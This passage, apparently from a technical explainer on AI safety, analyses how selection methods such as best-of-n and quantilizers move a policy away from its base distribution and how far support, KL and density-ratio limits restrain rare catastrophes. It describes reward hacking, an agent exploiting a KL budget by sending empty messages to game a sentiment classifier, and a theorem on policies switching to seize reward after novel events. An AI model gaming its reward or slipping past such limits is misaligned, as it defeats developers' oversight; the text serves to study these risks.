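Researchers used ln n − (n−1)/n for years as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound.

The derivation above assumed that every rank belongs to a different output. An output with a base probability of 0.2 takes up a fifth of the ranks, and best-of-n can only raise or lower its probability as a block. In the formula, the density ratio varies inside the block, but the true divergence uses the block's average ratio, so it can be lower than the formula's value but not higher.

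Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws. For n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 nats. The formula also overestimates the divergence for real models on questions that have one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula's value was well above the true divergence even at around 20 samples.

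Ties have the same effect. If a checker passes 10% of outputs and can't rank the ones that pass, best-of-10 adds 0.89 nats instead of 1.40. Best-of-100 adds 2.30 instead of 3.62, because nearly every selected output already passes and more draws can't raise its score. Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes that every output has a unique score. Mroueh extends the bound to cover ties and shows that the formula is exact if scores are continuous and no two outputs share one.

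For long texts the error is usually negligible. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 10 and δ = one in a million, that is about 0.0002 nats. The error becomes large when n is so big that the best output is likely to appear many times among the n samples.

The true divergence can also stay nearly flat as n grows and then rise sharply. One example in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* has five outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. Best-of-100 adds about 1.4 nats, since it mostly finds the second-best output, and doubling the number of draws hardly changes this. The rare output usually turns up only as n approaches 10,000, and the divergence then climbs toward 9.2 nats. A developer who tested only modest values of n would miss this increase.

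### Soft best-of-n

Exponential weighting gives the best tradeoff between score and divergence, but nobody can sample from it directly with a language model because its normalizing constant is a sum over every text the model could write. Best-of-n is easy to run, and some theoretical work treats it as a substitute. It approximates exponential weighting in certain limits, but *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that it doesn't necessarily do so at ordinary values of n.

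*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has an example with three outputs:

| Output | Score | Base probability | Density ratio, best-of-2 | Density ratio, exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.016 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Middle | 0.164 | 20% | 1.70 | 1.07 |
| Best | 0.820 | 5% | 1.95 | 3.16 |

Both columns of ratios have a divergence of about 0.084 nats, but best-of-2 raises the mean score from 0.086 to 0.145, while exponential weighting raises it to 0.174. Best-of-2 uses only the order of the scores, so much of its divergence comes from reweighting the middle output, which scores barely higher than the worst.

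In soft best-of-n, the developer draws n samples and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β), so the choice depends on the sizes of the scores. This approaches ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks toward zero. As β grows, the choice among the n samples becomes uniform, which is equivalent to sampling once from the base model. With β fixed, the result approaches exponential weighting as n increases, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

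For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With β = 0.5 and 100 samples, the bound is 0.014 nats. With β = 0.1 it is 55 nats, which is too large to be useful, and reducing it to 0.1 nats would take about 55,000 samples. Strong exponential weighting can concentrate on outputs so rare that a small batch is unlikely to contain any.

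Soft best-of-n can fall short of the exponential weighting it approximates, but Phan and colleagues prove that it is never farther from the base model in KL divergence. It also returns one of n draws, so its density ratio to the base model is at most n, even if the score has no upper limit. Exponential weighting has no such bound when scores are normally distributed.

An earlier bound needs only the range of the scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that for scores between 0 and R the divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model is at most

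ln[n / (1 + (n−1) exp(−R/β))].

(Their β is the inverse of the one here.) With ten samples, R = 1 and β = 0.5, the bound is 1.51 nats. It is the logarithm of the largest density ratio any single output could have. An output would reach that ratio only if it scored R and all the other draws scored 0. The divergence is an average over all outputs, so it is often far lower than the bound.

Randomizing the number of samples is another way to approximate exponential weighting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one and runs best-of-n with that many samples. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of that of exponential weighting with the same mean score.

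### An older measure of optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed measuring optimization in bits. The measure is based on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent achieved. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, so an outcome in the best millionth counts as about 20 bits.

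In the claims office, the attempt ranked 100th out of 1,000 has a share of one tenth, so it counts as 3.32 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, which equals the KL divergence of the best-tenth filter. The top attempt counts as 10 bits. Without any selection, an attempt picked at random from all 1,000 still averages about 1.4 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, while its KL divergence is zero. A random pick from the best 100 averages about 4.7 bits. The difference between these averages is 3.3 bits, which matches the filter's divergence, but this match is specific to filters. For best-of-10, the same subtraction gives 2.8 bits, while the divergence is 2.0.

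A commenter on the post objected to counting every outcome at least as good as the actual one, and argued that to judge whether an optimizer was at work, one should compare how likely the actual outcome is with and without one. If any optimizer present would certainly achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though fewer than one outcome in a thousand is as good. KL divergence avoids this problem because it averages the logarithm of that likelihood ratio. The office filter's 2.30 nats mean that an attempt from the selected distribution is, on average, 10 times as likely with filtering as without it.

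Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. On Yudkowsky's measure, the AI exerts at most about one bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds an enormous structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. This is a serious gap if one cares about side effects. KL divergence has the same gap when calculated over coin flips, but not when calculated over everything the AI does, because ordinary behavior almost never includes anything like such a project.

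Both measures also need a baseline. Yudkowsky's can be a simple count of all possible states, whereas the figures in this section use the demonstrators' own behavior. Random clicking would very rarely close even one claim in 100 steps, so relative to random clicking, even the slowest worker's attempts contain many bits of optimization. The KL divergence from the workers' own behavior excludes those bits. A perfect copy of a demonstrator has a divergence of zero, even if that demonstrator is a chess grandmaster or a professional fraudster.

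### What the number leaves out

The size of the divergence doesn't determine which behaviors become more common. Suppose the office developer had ranked attempts by the share of claims decided correctly and again kept the best tenth. The filter would still add 2.30 nats with a largest ratio of 10, but receipt-skipping would probably have become rarer instead of three times as common. The developer has to count behaviors before and after selection to find out which became more common.

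The KL divergence doesn't show whether the score is any good. Khalaf and colleagues prove that as best-of-n selects harder, the average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The KL divergence and the average proxy reward rise in all four cases, so a developer can't use either to determine which case applies. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, Aminian and colleagues found that answer quality fell at large n when a weak reward model selected the answers, and that soft best-of-n made the decline smaller.

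The formulas describe the selected distribution, but a model trained on it can end up closer to the demonstrators or farther away. It may end up closer partly because some demonstrations are selected for luck. In the earlier example with two levers, keeping the 75% of pulls that succeeded shifts the joint distribution of lever and reward by ln(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats, but shifts the clone's choice of lever by only 0.06 nats. Stopping training early has a similar effect. A model that behaves like the original workers half the time and like the best tenth the other half diverges from the original workers by 0.63 nats instead of 2.30.

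Memorizing the recordings has the opposite effect. If the workers could produce a million equally likely attempts, an exact best-tenth filter would leave 100,000 of them. A model that can only replay the 100 recordings it trained on would make each of those 10,000 times as likely as before. Its divergence would be 9.2 nats, four times what the filter's formula gives.

If the base distribution is itself a model, the developer can check this directly by sampling from the trained model and averaging the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. In the claims office, the attempts came from people, whose probabilities aren't available. The nearest substitute for a base model would be a second clone, trained the same way on all 1,000 attempts.

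## Filtering people, whole attempts or single steps

A developer who keeps the best tenth of the demonstrations can filter by person, by attempt or by step. In the claims office, this means keeping the 5 best people, the 100 best attempts, or the best tenth of the actions at every step. Each choice leaves about 10,000 steps to train on, but filtering by step can add 100 times as much optimization to an attempt as filtering by person or by attempt.

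Robotics researchers have reasons to filter demonstrations by operator, by whole attempt or by single step. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, attribute the uneven quality of robot demonstrations partly to differences in the operators' skill. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the top fraction of whole trajectories, and mentions more sophisticated variants that select single transitions. *SCIZOR* (2025) removes individual pairs of situation and action, because discarding whole recordings ignores differences in quality within them.

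### Adding up the divergence

KL divergence adds up over a sequence of events. If x happens and then y, the chain rule states that

KL(p(x,y)‖b(x,y)) = KL(p(x)‖b(x)) + E_p[KL(p(y|x)‖b(y|x))].

The last term is the divergence of y given x, averaged over the values of x that occur after selection. The rule holds because the probability of the pair is b(x) times b(y|x), and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

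To apply it to people, let x be the person and y the attempt. Keeping 5 people out of 50 makes each of them ten times as likely, so the first term is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Each person still works as before, so the second term is zero. The clone usually isn't given the identity of the person it is copying, and the distribution of attempts alone can diverge by less than 2.30 nats. If all 50 people worked in the same way, choosing among them would not change that distribution at all.

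Keeping the best 100 attempts also adds at most 2.30 nats, but by the chain rule this total is a sum over the 100 steps of an attempt, so the average is at most 0.023 nats per step. A step filter that keeps the best tenth of the actions people took in each situation can add 2.30 nats at every step, for a total of up to 230 nats over 100 steps.

| What the developer filters | Maximum KL for one attempt | Maximum density ratio for one attempt |
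|---|---|---|
| People | 2.30 nats | 10 |
| Attempts | 2.30 nats | 10 |
| Steps | 230 nats | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The step filter reaches its maximum only if people vary in what they do at every step. The filter has nothing to select at a step where everyone clicks the same button, so if only 10 of the 100 steps involve a real choice, the limit is 23 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove a similar result for language models that select in blocks. The model generates n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. The divergence is at most the number of blocks times the best-of-n formula. For a 100-token answer with n = 10, the bound is 1.40 nats if the model selects once, 14 if every ten tokens and 140 if every token.

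*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this bound to report how far its method could move a model. With blocks of 16 tokens, the bound was 2.9 nats for 2 candidates per block and 27.7 nats for 16. Choosing once among 16 whole answers would have moved the model by at most 1.8 nats.

### Joining good moments

The step filter improves performance so much because it doesn't need one person to do everything well in the same attempt. Suppose each of the 100 steps goes well half the time, independently of the others, and the score is the number of good steps. The average attempt scores 50, and the best tenth of attempts average about 59. Choosing the better of two candidate actions at each step raises the average to 75. A worker would need about 3.5 million complete attempts to expect one that scores 75 or more.

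*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves the general pattern for scores that add up over independent steps. To raise the average score per step by a given amount, the number of whole sequences a developer must sample grows exponentially with their length, while the number of candidates needed at each step doesn't depend on length. Language models don't fit these assumptions neatly, but *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced selection in blocks, which reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with as little as a tenth of the samples.

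Exponential weighting is an exception. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so under the same assumptions, weighting whole attempts by exp(total score/β) has the same target as weighting each step by exp(step score/β). The number of recorded attempts limits how much selection this can add, because reweighting 1,000 attempts can't make any of them more than 1,000 times as likely.

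Joining steps can also produce behavior that no person showed. Say a tenth of the office workers raise the payment limit at the start of an attempt, which saves time later, and always recheck the payments at the end. The others never raise the limit and skip the recheck. If the final screen looks the same either way, a filter for speed will keep the steps that raise the limit and the steps that skip the recheck. The copy then does both every time, although no worker ever did both in the same attempt.

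Cloning causes part of the problem. A plain clone whose only input is the current screen has no information about which kind of worker it is copying, so it combines the two actions in 9% of attempts even without the filter. The filter raises this to 100%, which adds 2.4 nats relative to the plain clone. Relative to the workers, the divergence is infinite. The limit of 230 nats therefore applies only if the base distribution is a clone that chooses step by step. For it to hold relative to the workers, the clone must also reproduce which of their actions occur together in the same attempt. A policy whose input includes the whole attempt so far would do better here, because everyone in the recordings who raised the limit also rechecked the payments.

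Filtering whole attempts doesn't favor the dangerous combination, because no recorded attempt contains it. But a model trained to imitate those attempts can still produce it by accident if it doesn't remember its earlier steps.

Researchers often want this joining, which they call trajectory stitching. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sets of recordings. In the first set, some attempts reach a junction but always take the wrong turn there. Attempts in the second set start elsewhere, reach the same junction and turn toward the goal. Every attempt from the first starting point scores zero, so ranking those attempts can't show that the goal is reachable from there. Dynamic programming can find the route by joining the two halves, because it works backward from the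 end and gives each situation the value of the best action available in it.

Another of their examples shows how many recordings whole-attempt methods can need. The first action leads to one of two branches, and each good action earns twice as much reward in the better branch. Demonstrators rarely act well there, so most attempts with a moderate score come from the worse branch. At a score of 3, for instance, 94% of attempts come from the worse branch. Only very high scores indicate the better branch. With 20 steps, a method that conditions on the score of the whole attempt needs about ten billion attempts to collect enough with such high scores. Dynamic programming needs only recordings that cover the individual steps.

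This is a strong reason to select steps. But it also means the copy can follow a plan that no person has ever completed, so the recordings don't show whether the whole plan is safe.

### Persistence across tasks

The person filter and the attempt filter have the same limit for one attempt, but the limits differ once the copy does many tasks. Suppose the developer picks 5 people and the copy then does 1,000 tasks, imitating one of those people throughout. The chain rule gives ln 10 for the single choice of person and zero for everything afterward, so the total is still at most 2.30 nats. An attempt filter can add 2.30 nats on every task, or about 2,300 in total.

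The difference matters for harms that take several tasks to complete. Suppose 2% of attempts, spread evenly over the workers, leave a false entry in the accounts, and real damage requires false entries in five tasks in a row. Without filtering, this would happen about once in 300 million runs of five tasks. An attempt filter can make false entries ten times as common, which raises the chance of five in a row 100,000-fold, to about 1 in 3,000. A fixed choice of people can make five in a row at most ten times as likely.

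Filtering by person does not protect against a habit that one person shows in every task. If 1 worker in 50 always makes false entries and is among the 5 selected, the chance of damage rises from 2% to 20%.

The advantage of filtering people also depends on the clone imitating the same person throughout. An ordinary clone has no input specifying whom to imitate, so it may in effect draw a new person for each task, or even for each step. Filtering people can then add up to 2.30 nats per task, even relative to a clone of all 50 people that switches in the same way.

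### Luck and skill

An attempt's success depends partly on the worker's actions and partly on luck. Because an attempt alternates between the worker's actions and the world's responses, the chain rule can split the filter's nats into two parts. One measures the change in how the selected workers act, and the other measures the change in how the world seems to respond. A clone can reproduce only the actions. In the earlier example with two levers, luck accounted for 0.23 of the filter's 0.29 nats.

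Suppose that the office workers' skill has a standard deviation of 3 claims, and that luck adds a standard deviation of 6 claims to each attempt. The best tenth of attempts then beat the office average by about 11.8 claims, but only 2.4 of those come from skill. A clone of those attempts would lose the other 9.4. Averaging each person's 20 attempts removes much of the luck. The 5 people with the highest averages beat the office average by only about 5.6 claims, but 4.7 of those come from skill, so a clone of these people would do better than a clone of the best attempts.

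A clone can also learn to gamble from demonstrations that succeeded by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, which the demonstrator chooses equally often. The safe action always yields a reward of 1. One gamble yields 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average reward is −2.5. The other gamble averages −5.

Now keep only the attempts that earned exactly 1. All of the safe attempts survive, along with half of the attempts at the first gamble. The kept data is therefore two-thirds safe and one-third gambling, and every attempt in it earned 1. A clone copies those proportions, but its gambles lose as often as anyone else's. Its average is

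(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17.

This is better than the demonstrator's average of about −2.2, but a policy that always chose the safe action would earn 1. More recordings don't help, because the filter removes every losing gamble from them. The clone therefore learns from data in which the gamble always wins, which no policy could have produced in the real environment.

Paster and colleagues found the same problem in a version of Connect Four where the opponent sometimes fails to defend the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who always attacked there, relying on the opponent not to defend. An agent trained to imitate winning games couldn't win reliably.

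Filtering harder can make this worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that always gives a reward of 10 with one that gives 100 only 1% of the time, for an average of 1. If 1,000 recordings are split evenly between the two actions, about 5 will show the reward of 100.

| Attempts kept | Share that gamble | Clone's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50% | 5.5 |
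| Best 100 | 5% | 9.55 |
| Best 5 | 100% | 1 |

Keeping the best tenth nearly solves the problem, but keeping only the very best attempts teaches the clone to gamble every time.

### Selecting only what the policy controls

Paster and colleagues prove that imitation reliably achieves the outcome it selects for only if the selection doesn't change how the world responds to a given history of actions. In terms of the chain rule, all of the divergence must come from the policy's choices. To meet this condition, they group attempts so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help a model predict what the world does next. They then label each attempt with its group's average return and train a policy to imitate attempts with a chosen label. In the gambling example, there could be one group per action, with labels of −5, −2.5 and 1. A developer who asks for 1 now gets the safe action, because a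 gamble has the same label whether it wins or loses.

*Dichotomy of Control* builds the same condition into training. A network compresses what happens later in each attempt into a short summary, and the policy learns to predict actions from that summary and the history so far. Training penalizes the summary for containing information about rewards or next situations beyond what the history and current action provide. If someone gambles and wins, the summary can include the decision to gamble but not the win.

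A separate model learns the average return for each summary. A developer then samples many summaries, picks the one with the highest predicted return and has the policy act on it. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's actual average return equals the predicted one, assuming that the recordings reflect how the world behaves and that training introduces no errors.

*Dichotomy of Control* tested this on two levers. In one setting, the better lever wins 90% of the time, but the demonstrator pulls it only 10% of the time. The worse lever wins 10% of the time and gets the other 90% of the pulls. In 1,000 pulls, each lever therefore produces about 90 wins. A policy cloned from the wins pulls both levers equally often and succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% for the demonstrator and 90% for always pulling the better lever. The paper's own method came close to the best possible result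 in this setting and in the others it tested.

The method still uses a score to pick the best of n summaries, which is a form of best-of-n. If the score is a flawed proxy, removing luck makes the selection better at raising that proxy. Yang and colleagues note that their method doesn't solve the stitching problem.

### What else gets through the filter

Choosing people brings in their habits along with their skill. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) notes that studies of human demonstrations find large differences between operators. A developer who picks the 5 fastest workers will also get their ways of handling receipts and passwords. The filter can also favor people who take risks. If a shortcut saves time but causes a disaster in 1 attempt out of 100, a worker who always uses it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 recorded attempts without one. That worker will then look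 better than a careful colleague, and averaging the 20 scores won't reveal the risk because none of those attempts ended in disaster.

An attempt filter keeps attempts that succeeded by luck, as well as mistakes that didn't affect the outcome. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates training data for office agents, deliberately accepts attempts with tool errors if the agent recovers and reaches a verified result. This can be useful, since a clone trained only on attempts without mistakes may not be able to recover from one. But the clone also learns to make the mistake. A step filter could drop the mistake and keep the recovery.

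A filter on single steps needs a score for each step, but a single click has no outcome of its own. Developers usually use a value estimate, a model's prediction of how well the attempt will end if it continues from that step. Selecting by this estimate favors actions that the model overrates. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 claims. The action that looks best will seem about 0.15 claims better than it is. Over 100 steps, the filter would appear to gain 15 claims without any real improvement.

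These errors can do more damage than luck because an error in the value estimate affects the selection wherever the same situation appears, while a worker's lucky batch of claims won't recur when the clone runs. If the model overrates approving a claim without opening its attachment, the filter will favor doing so on every claim.

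## Which safety guarantees survive: limits on support, on KL and on the density ratio

When a score overrates a bad action, selecting by that score makes the action more common. How much more common depends on what keeps the trained policy close to the base distribution. The three kinds of limit in use, on support, on KL and on the density ratio, differ greatly in how well they prevent rare disasters from becoming more common.

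### Three promises

A support limit means that the new policy p does only things the base policy b might do, so p(x) = 0 wherever b(x) = 0. A KL limit keeps the average log ratio, E_p[log(p(x)/b(x))], below some number. A density-ratio limit ensures that no behavior becomes more than C times as likely as it was under b, so p(x) ≤ C b(x) for every x.

The limit on the density ratio is the strongest of the three. If no ratio exceeds C, the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, can't exceed log C. A finite KL divergence in turn rules out everything outside the support, because the log ratio there would be infinite. The weaker limits don't imply the stronger ones. Exponential weighting of normally distributed scores gives a finite KL divergence but an unbounded ratio, and an agent that always takes the best-scoring action in the support satisfies only the support limit.

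A top-fraction filter keeps all three promises, with C = 1/q.

### The quantilizer's bound

Taylor's limit on the cost of a quantilizer follows from the density ratio in one line. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the damage an attempt does. A quantilizer has p(x) ≤ b(x)/q, so

E_p[c] = Σ p(x) c(x) ≤ Σ b(x) c(x)/q = E_b[c]/q.

The average cost of the top tenth is therefore at most 10 times that of the base, and for the top hundredth it is at most 100 times. The developer doesn't need to know the cost function, because the bound holds for every nonnegative cost, including harms the developer never thought of.

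Only a limit on the density ratio can guarantee this bound for every cost function. If the cost is 1 for one behavior x and 0 for all others, the bound becomes p(x) ≤ b(x)/q. The same argument applies to every behavior, so the ratio p(x)/b(x) can never exceed 1/q.

MIRI applies the idea to an old objection to agents that settle for a good enough result. The objection is that such an agent might build a maximizer, which would deliver that result very reliably. If the people in the base distribution would build a maximizer in 1 attempt in 1,000,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in at most 1 in 100,000.

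The bound is much less useful for common faults. In the claims office, skipping receipts causes a hidden loss of 36 claims and happens in 20% of attempts, so the average hidden loss is 7.2. The bound on the average for the best tenth is 72, which is twice what any single attempt can lose. The actual average after filtering is 21.6.

The guarantee also depends on the cost never being negative. Carey considers hidden effects that can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of all attempts do 100 points of hidden good and the other half do 100 points of hidden harm. The demonstrators' average is zero, but a filter that happened to keep only the harmful attempts would lose 100 points every time. Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits with an upper limit c. If the demonstrators' average hidden reward is at least −k, the quantilizer's is at least −k/q − c(1−q)/q. With no upper limit on the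 benefit, this guarantee disappears for every q below 1. If the harm has no limit either, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

### A catastrophe with a probability of one in a million

Suppose one attempt in a million under the base distribution ends in catastrophe. Keeping only the best tenth of attempts can raise this rate to at most 1 in 100,000.

That filter has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. Now suppose a developer promises only that the divergence stays below 2.30 nats, without saying how. By the chain rule, the divergence is the part due to whether a catastrophe happens plus the part due to everything else. The second part is zero if all other behavior keeps its relative frequencies, so the whole budget can go to the catastrophe. Write ε for its base probability and a for its new one. The two-outcome divergence is

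a ln(a/ε) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−ε)).

With ε = 0.000001 and a = 0.2, the first term is 0.2 × ln 200,000, or 2.44, and the second is −0.18. The sum is 2.26, slightly under the KL limit of 2.30 nats, which a = 0.203 reaches. The KL limit therefore allows the catastrophe in about 20% of attempts, whereas a support limit allows it in all of them.

Making the catastrophe rarer in the base barely changes the middle figure.

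| Base probability | Best-tenth filter, maximum | KL limit of 2.30 nats, maximum | Support limit, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% | 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 9.5% | 100% |

The KL limit is so weak here because the KL divergence needed to raise an event to a given probability grows only with the logarithm of how rare the event was among the demonstrators. If the demonstrators were a million times more careful, the highest probability the limit allows for the event would only halve.

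These are worst cases. Under exponential weighting, the catastrophe reaches 20% only if it scores about 12.4β higher than everything else. Best-of-26 also has a divergence of 2.30 nats, but its density ratio can't exceed 26. A developer who reports a divergence should therefore also report the selection rule, because the same divergence is compatible with a probability of catastrophe anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5.

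### The Rényi family

The KL and density-ratio limits belong to a single family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(p‖b) = (1/(α−1)) log E_p[(p(x)/b(x))^(α−1)].

Raising the order gives more weight to the largest ratios. As α approaches 1 the formula becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A top-fraction filter gives every surviving behavior the same ratio, so its divergence is ln(1/q) at every order. The orders differ in what else they would permit. For a limit of ln 10:

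| Order | What it limits | Maximum probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KL divergence | 20% |
| 1.5 | | 1.7% |
| 2 | log(1 + χ²) | 0.30% |
| 3 | | 0.046% |
| ∞ | log of the largest density ratio | 0.001% |

The forum post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* uses Rényi divergences to design agents that maximize their score minus a penalty proportional to the divergence of their behavior from a base such as human behavior. Order 1 gives exponential weighting, and infinite order gives a quantilizer.

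The support limit requires a divergence of order 1 or above to be finite, but doesn't limit its size. It differs from a limit on the order-0 divergence, which measures how much of the base's support the new policy covers. An agent can satisfy an order-0 limit by taking the highest-scoring action almost all the time and copying the base the rest of the time, which makes it practically a maximizer.

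The post also gives an example where the strictest limit, the one on the density ratio, keeps the AI from succeeding. Suppose an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person does. Its imitation of human solvers then rarely produces a correct grid. If the imitation succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 built on it succeeds at most once in 1,000. A KL limit of 2.30 nats would allow success 32% of the time, but it gives little assurance that the AI is using a human method. The KL limit lets rare solutions become much more common, and it does the same for rare catastrophes.

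### Why offline reinforcement learning often uses support limits

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward using only existing recordings. Many researchers in that field prefer the weakest of the three guarantees, the limit on support, which makes sense for their problem.

Many offline methods use dynamic programming, so if they greatly overestimate the value of an untried action, the error spreads back to earlier situations. An ordinary agent would try the action and discover the error, but an offline agent can't. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The algorithm estimated very large positive values, but its actual returns were negative, and more recordings didn't fix this.

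The remedy is to avoid actions that the data doesn't cover. Also keeping the agent close to the demonstrator's action frequencies only restricts how much it can improve. If the demonstrator picks uniformly at random among ten actions, a density-ratio limit of 2 lets the agent take the best action at most 20% of the time, even if the data clearly shows which one is best. A support limit lets the agent take it every time.

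Kumar and colleagues built this into an algorithm called BEAR. On a million recorded steps from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat both unconstrained training and an earlier method that stayed closer to the data. When they replaced its support constraint with a KL constraint, it worked well on near-optimal recordings but worse on the mediocre ones, even after careful tuning.

BEAR's theory uses a stricter definition of support than the one above. It excludes any action that the demonstrator takes with probability below a threshold ε. Since no probability exceeds 1, this also limits the density ratio to 1/ε at each step. A threshold of 1% rules out a click that the demonstrator makes one time in a million. But over 100 steps the ratio for a whole attempt could still reach 100¹⁰⁰, so the limit does not prevent a disaster that results from a series of clicks that each meet the threshold. In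 practice BEAR only approximates this restriction, by comparing small samples of the policy's actions with samples from the data.

Whether these limits help with safety depends on the source of the problem. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that the difficulty in offline reinforcement learning is thin data, while in reward hacking it is the reward itself. A support limit is a reasonable remedy for thin data but a poor one for a faulty reward. In the claims office, skipping receipts is well inside the support, and a support-limited agent that maximizes closed claims would do it on every attempt.

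### When the base is itself an imitation

All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution, which for a language model is usually a learned imitation of people. But the developer cares about the distance from the people being imitated.

Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, can be large between two policies even when both are close to a third. Suppose office workers never delete the claims database, but a clone of them deletes it with probability 0.1%. The workers' divergence from the clone is close to zero. A new policy identical to the clone has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the workers, because it sometimes does something they never do. If the developer then allows the new policy a divergence of up to 2.30 nats from the clone, it can delete the database about 43% of the time.

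Cloning keeps only KL(workers‖clone) small, but safety depends on KL(new policy‖workers).

#### The theorem about novel situations

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper suggests that a better imitator would not solve this. It concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, gives shorter programs more prior weight, and updates by Bayes' rule on everything the demonstrator has done. The theorem states that once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a small KL divergence of this imitator. The divergence needed doesn't depend on how long the agent will run or directly on how much training data there was, and the demonstrator's caution doesn't help.

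For any program that predicts the demonstrator, the proof constructs a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a reward maximizer. The second program is Δ bits longer, because it has to specify E, the reward function, one further number and a search procedure. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no recording can have lowered the second program's relative weight. The imitator therefore assigns the switch a probability of roughly 2^−Δ, and a policy that always switches has a KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits at most.

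If Δ were 20 bits and the imitator gave the switch exactly this share, the probability would be about one in a million, as in the earlier example. A KL limit of 20 bits over the agent's lifetime would allow it to switch every time, and a limit of 2.30 nats would allow it to switch one time in five. A quantilizer that chose its whole future course from the top tenth of the imitator's courses would switch at most once in 100,000 times. The density-ratio limit therefore still keeps the switch rare, but it doesn't rule the switch out, because it multiplies the imitator's small probability instead of the demonstrator's zero.

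More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is about an idealized procedure that nobody can run, and a real network might give much less probability to such a switch. It also only shows that a dangerous policy fits within the limit. Whether training would find that policy depends on how capable the agent is and whether seizing control of its reward is its best strategy.

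#### The experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in the language model Mixtral. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote a teacher's lines, and the unmodified model wrote the student's replies. The reward for each reply was a small sentiment classifier's rating of how positive it was. The researchers built the policy so that its total divergence from the base model over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

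The agent, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages, because these tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. With a KL budget of 20 nats, it also learned to drop the blank lines between turns, which fits more replies, and so more reward, into the same conversation. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, another empty message was the obvious continuation of the text, so the base model predicted it too, and sending more added almost nothing to the KL divergence.

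GPT-3.5-turbo compared the conversations in pairs. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

A policy within 10 nats of the base model can always behave in a way that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent moved farther from the human data than from the base model, which can happen because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. This is a plausibility argument, since nobody counted such conversations.

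Longer conversations with the same budget had at least as large a share of silent turns, even though the divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token therefore gives little reassurance, and developers should look at the total. The experiment shows an agent using a modest budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern that the imitator then helps to sustain. It does not confirm every part of the theory, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximizing reward, and the agent was far too weak to seek control over anything.

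#### An imitator that asks for help

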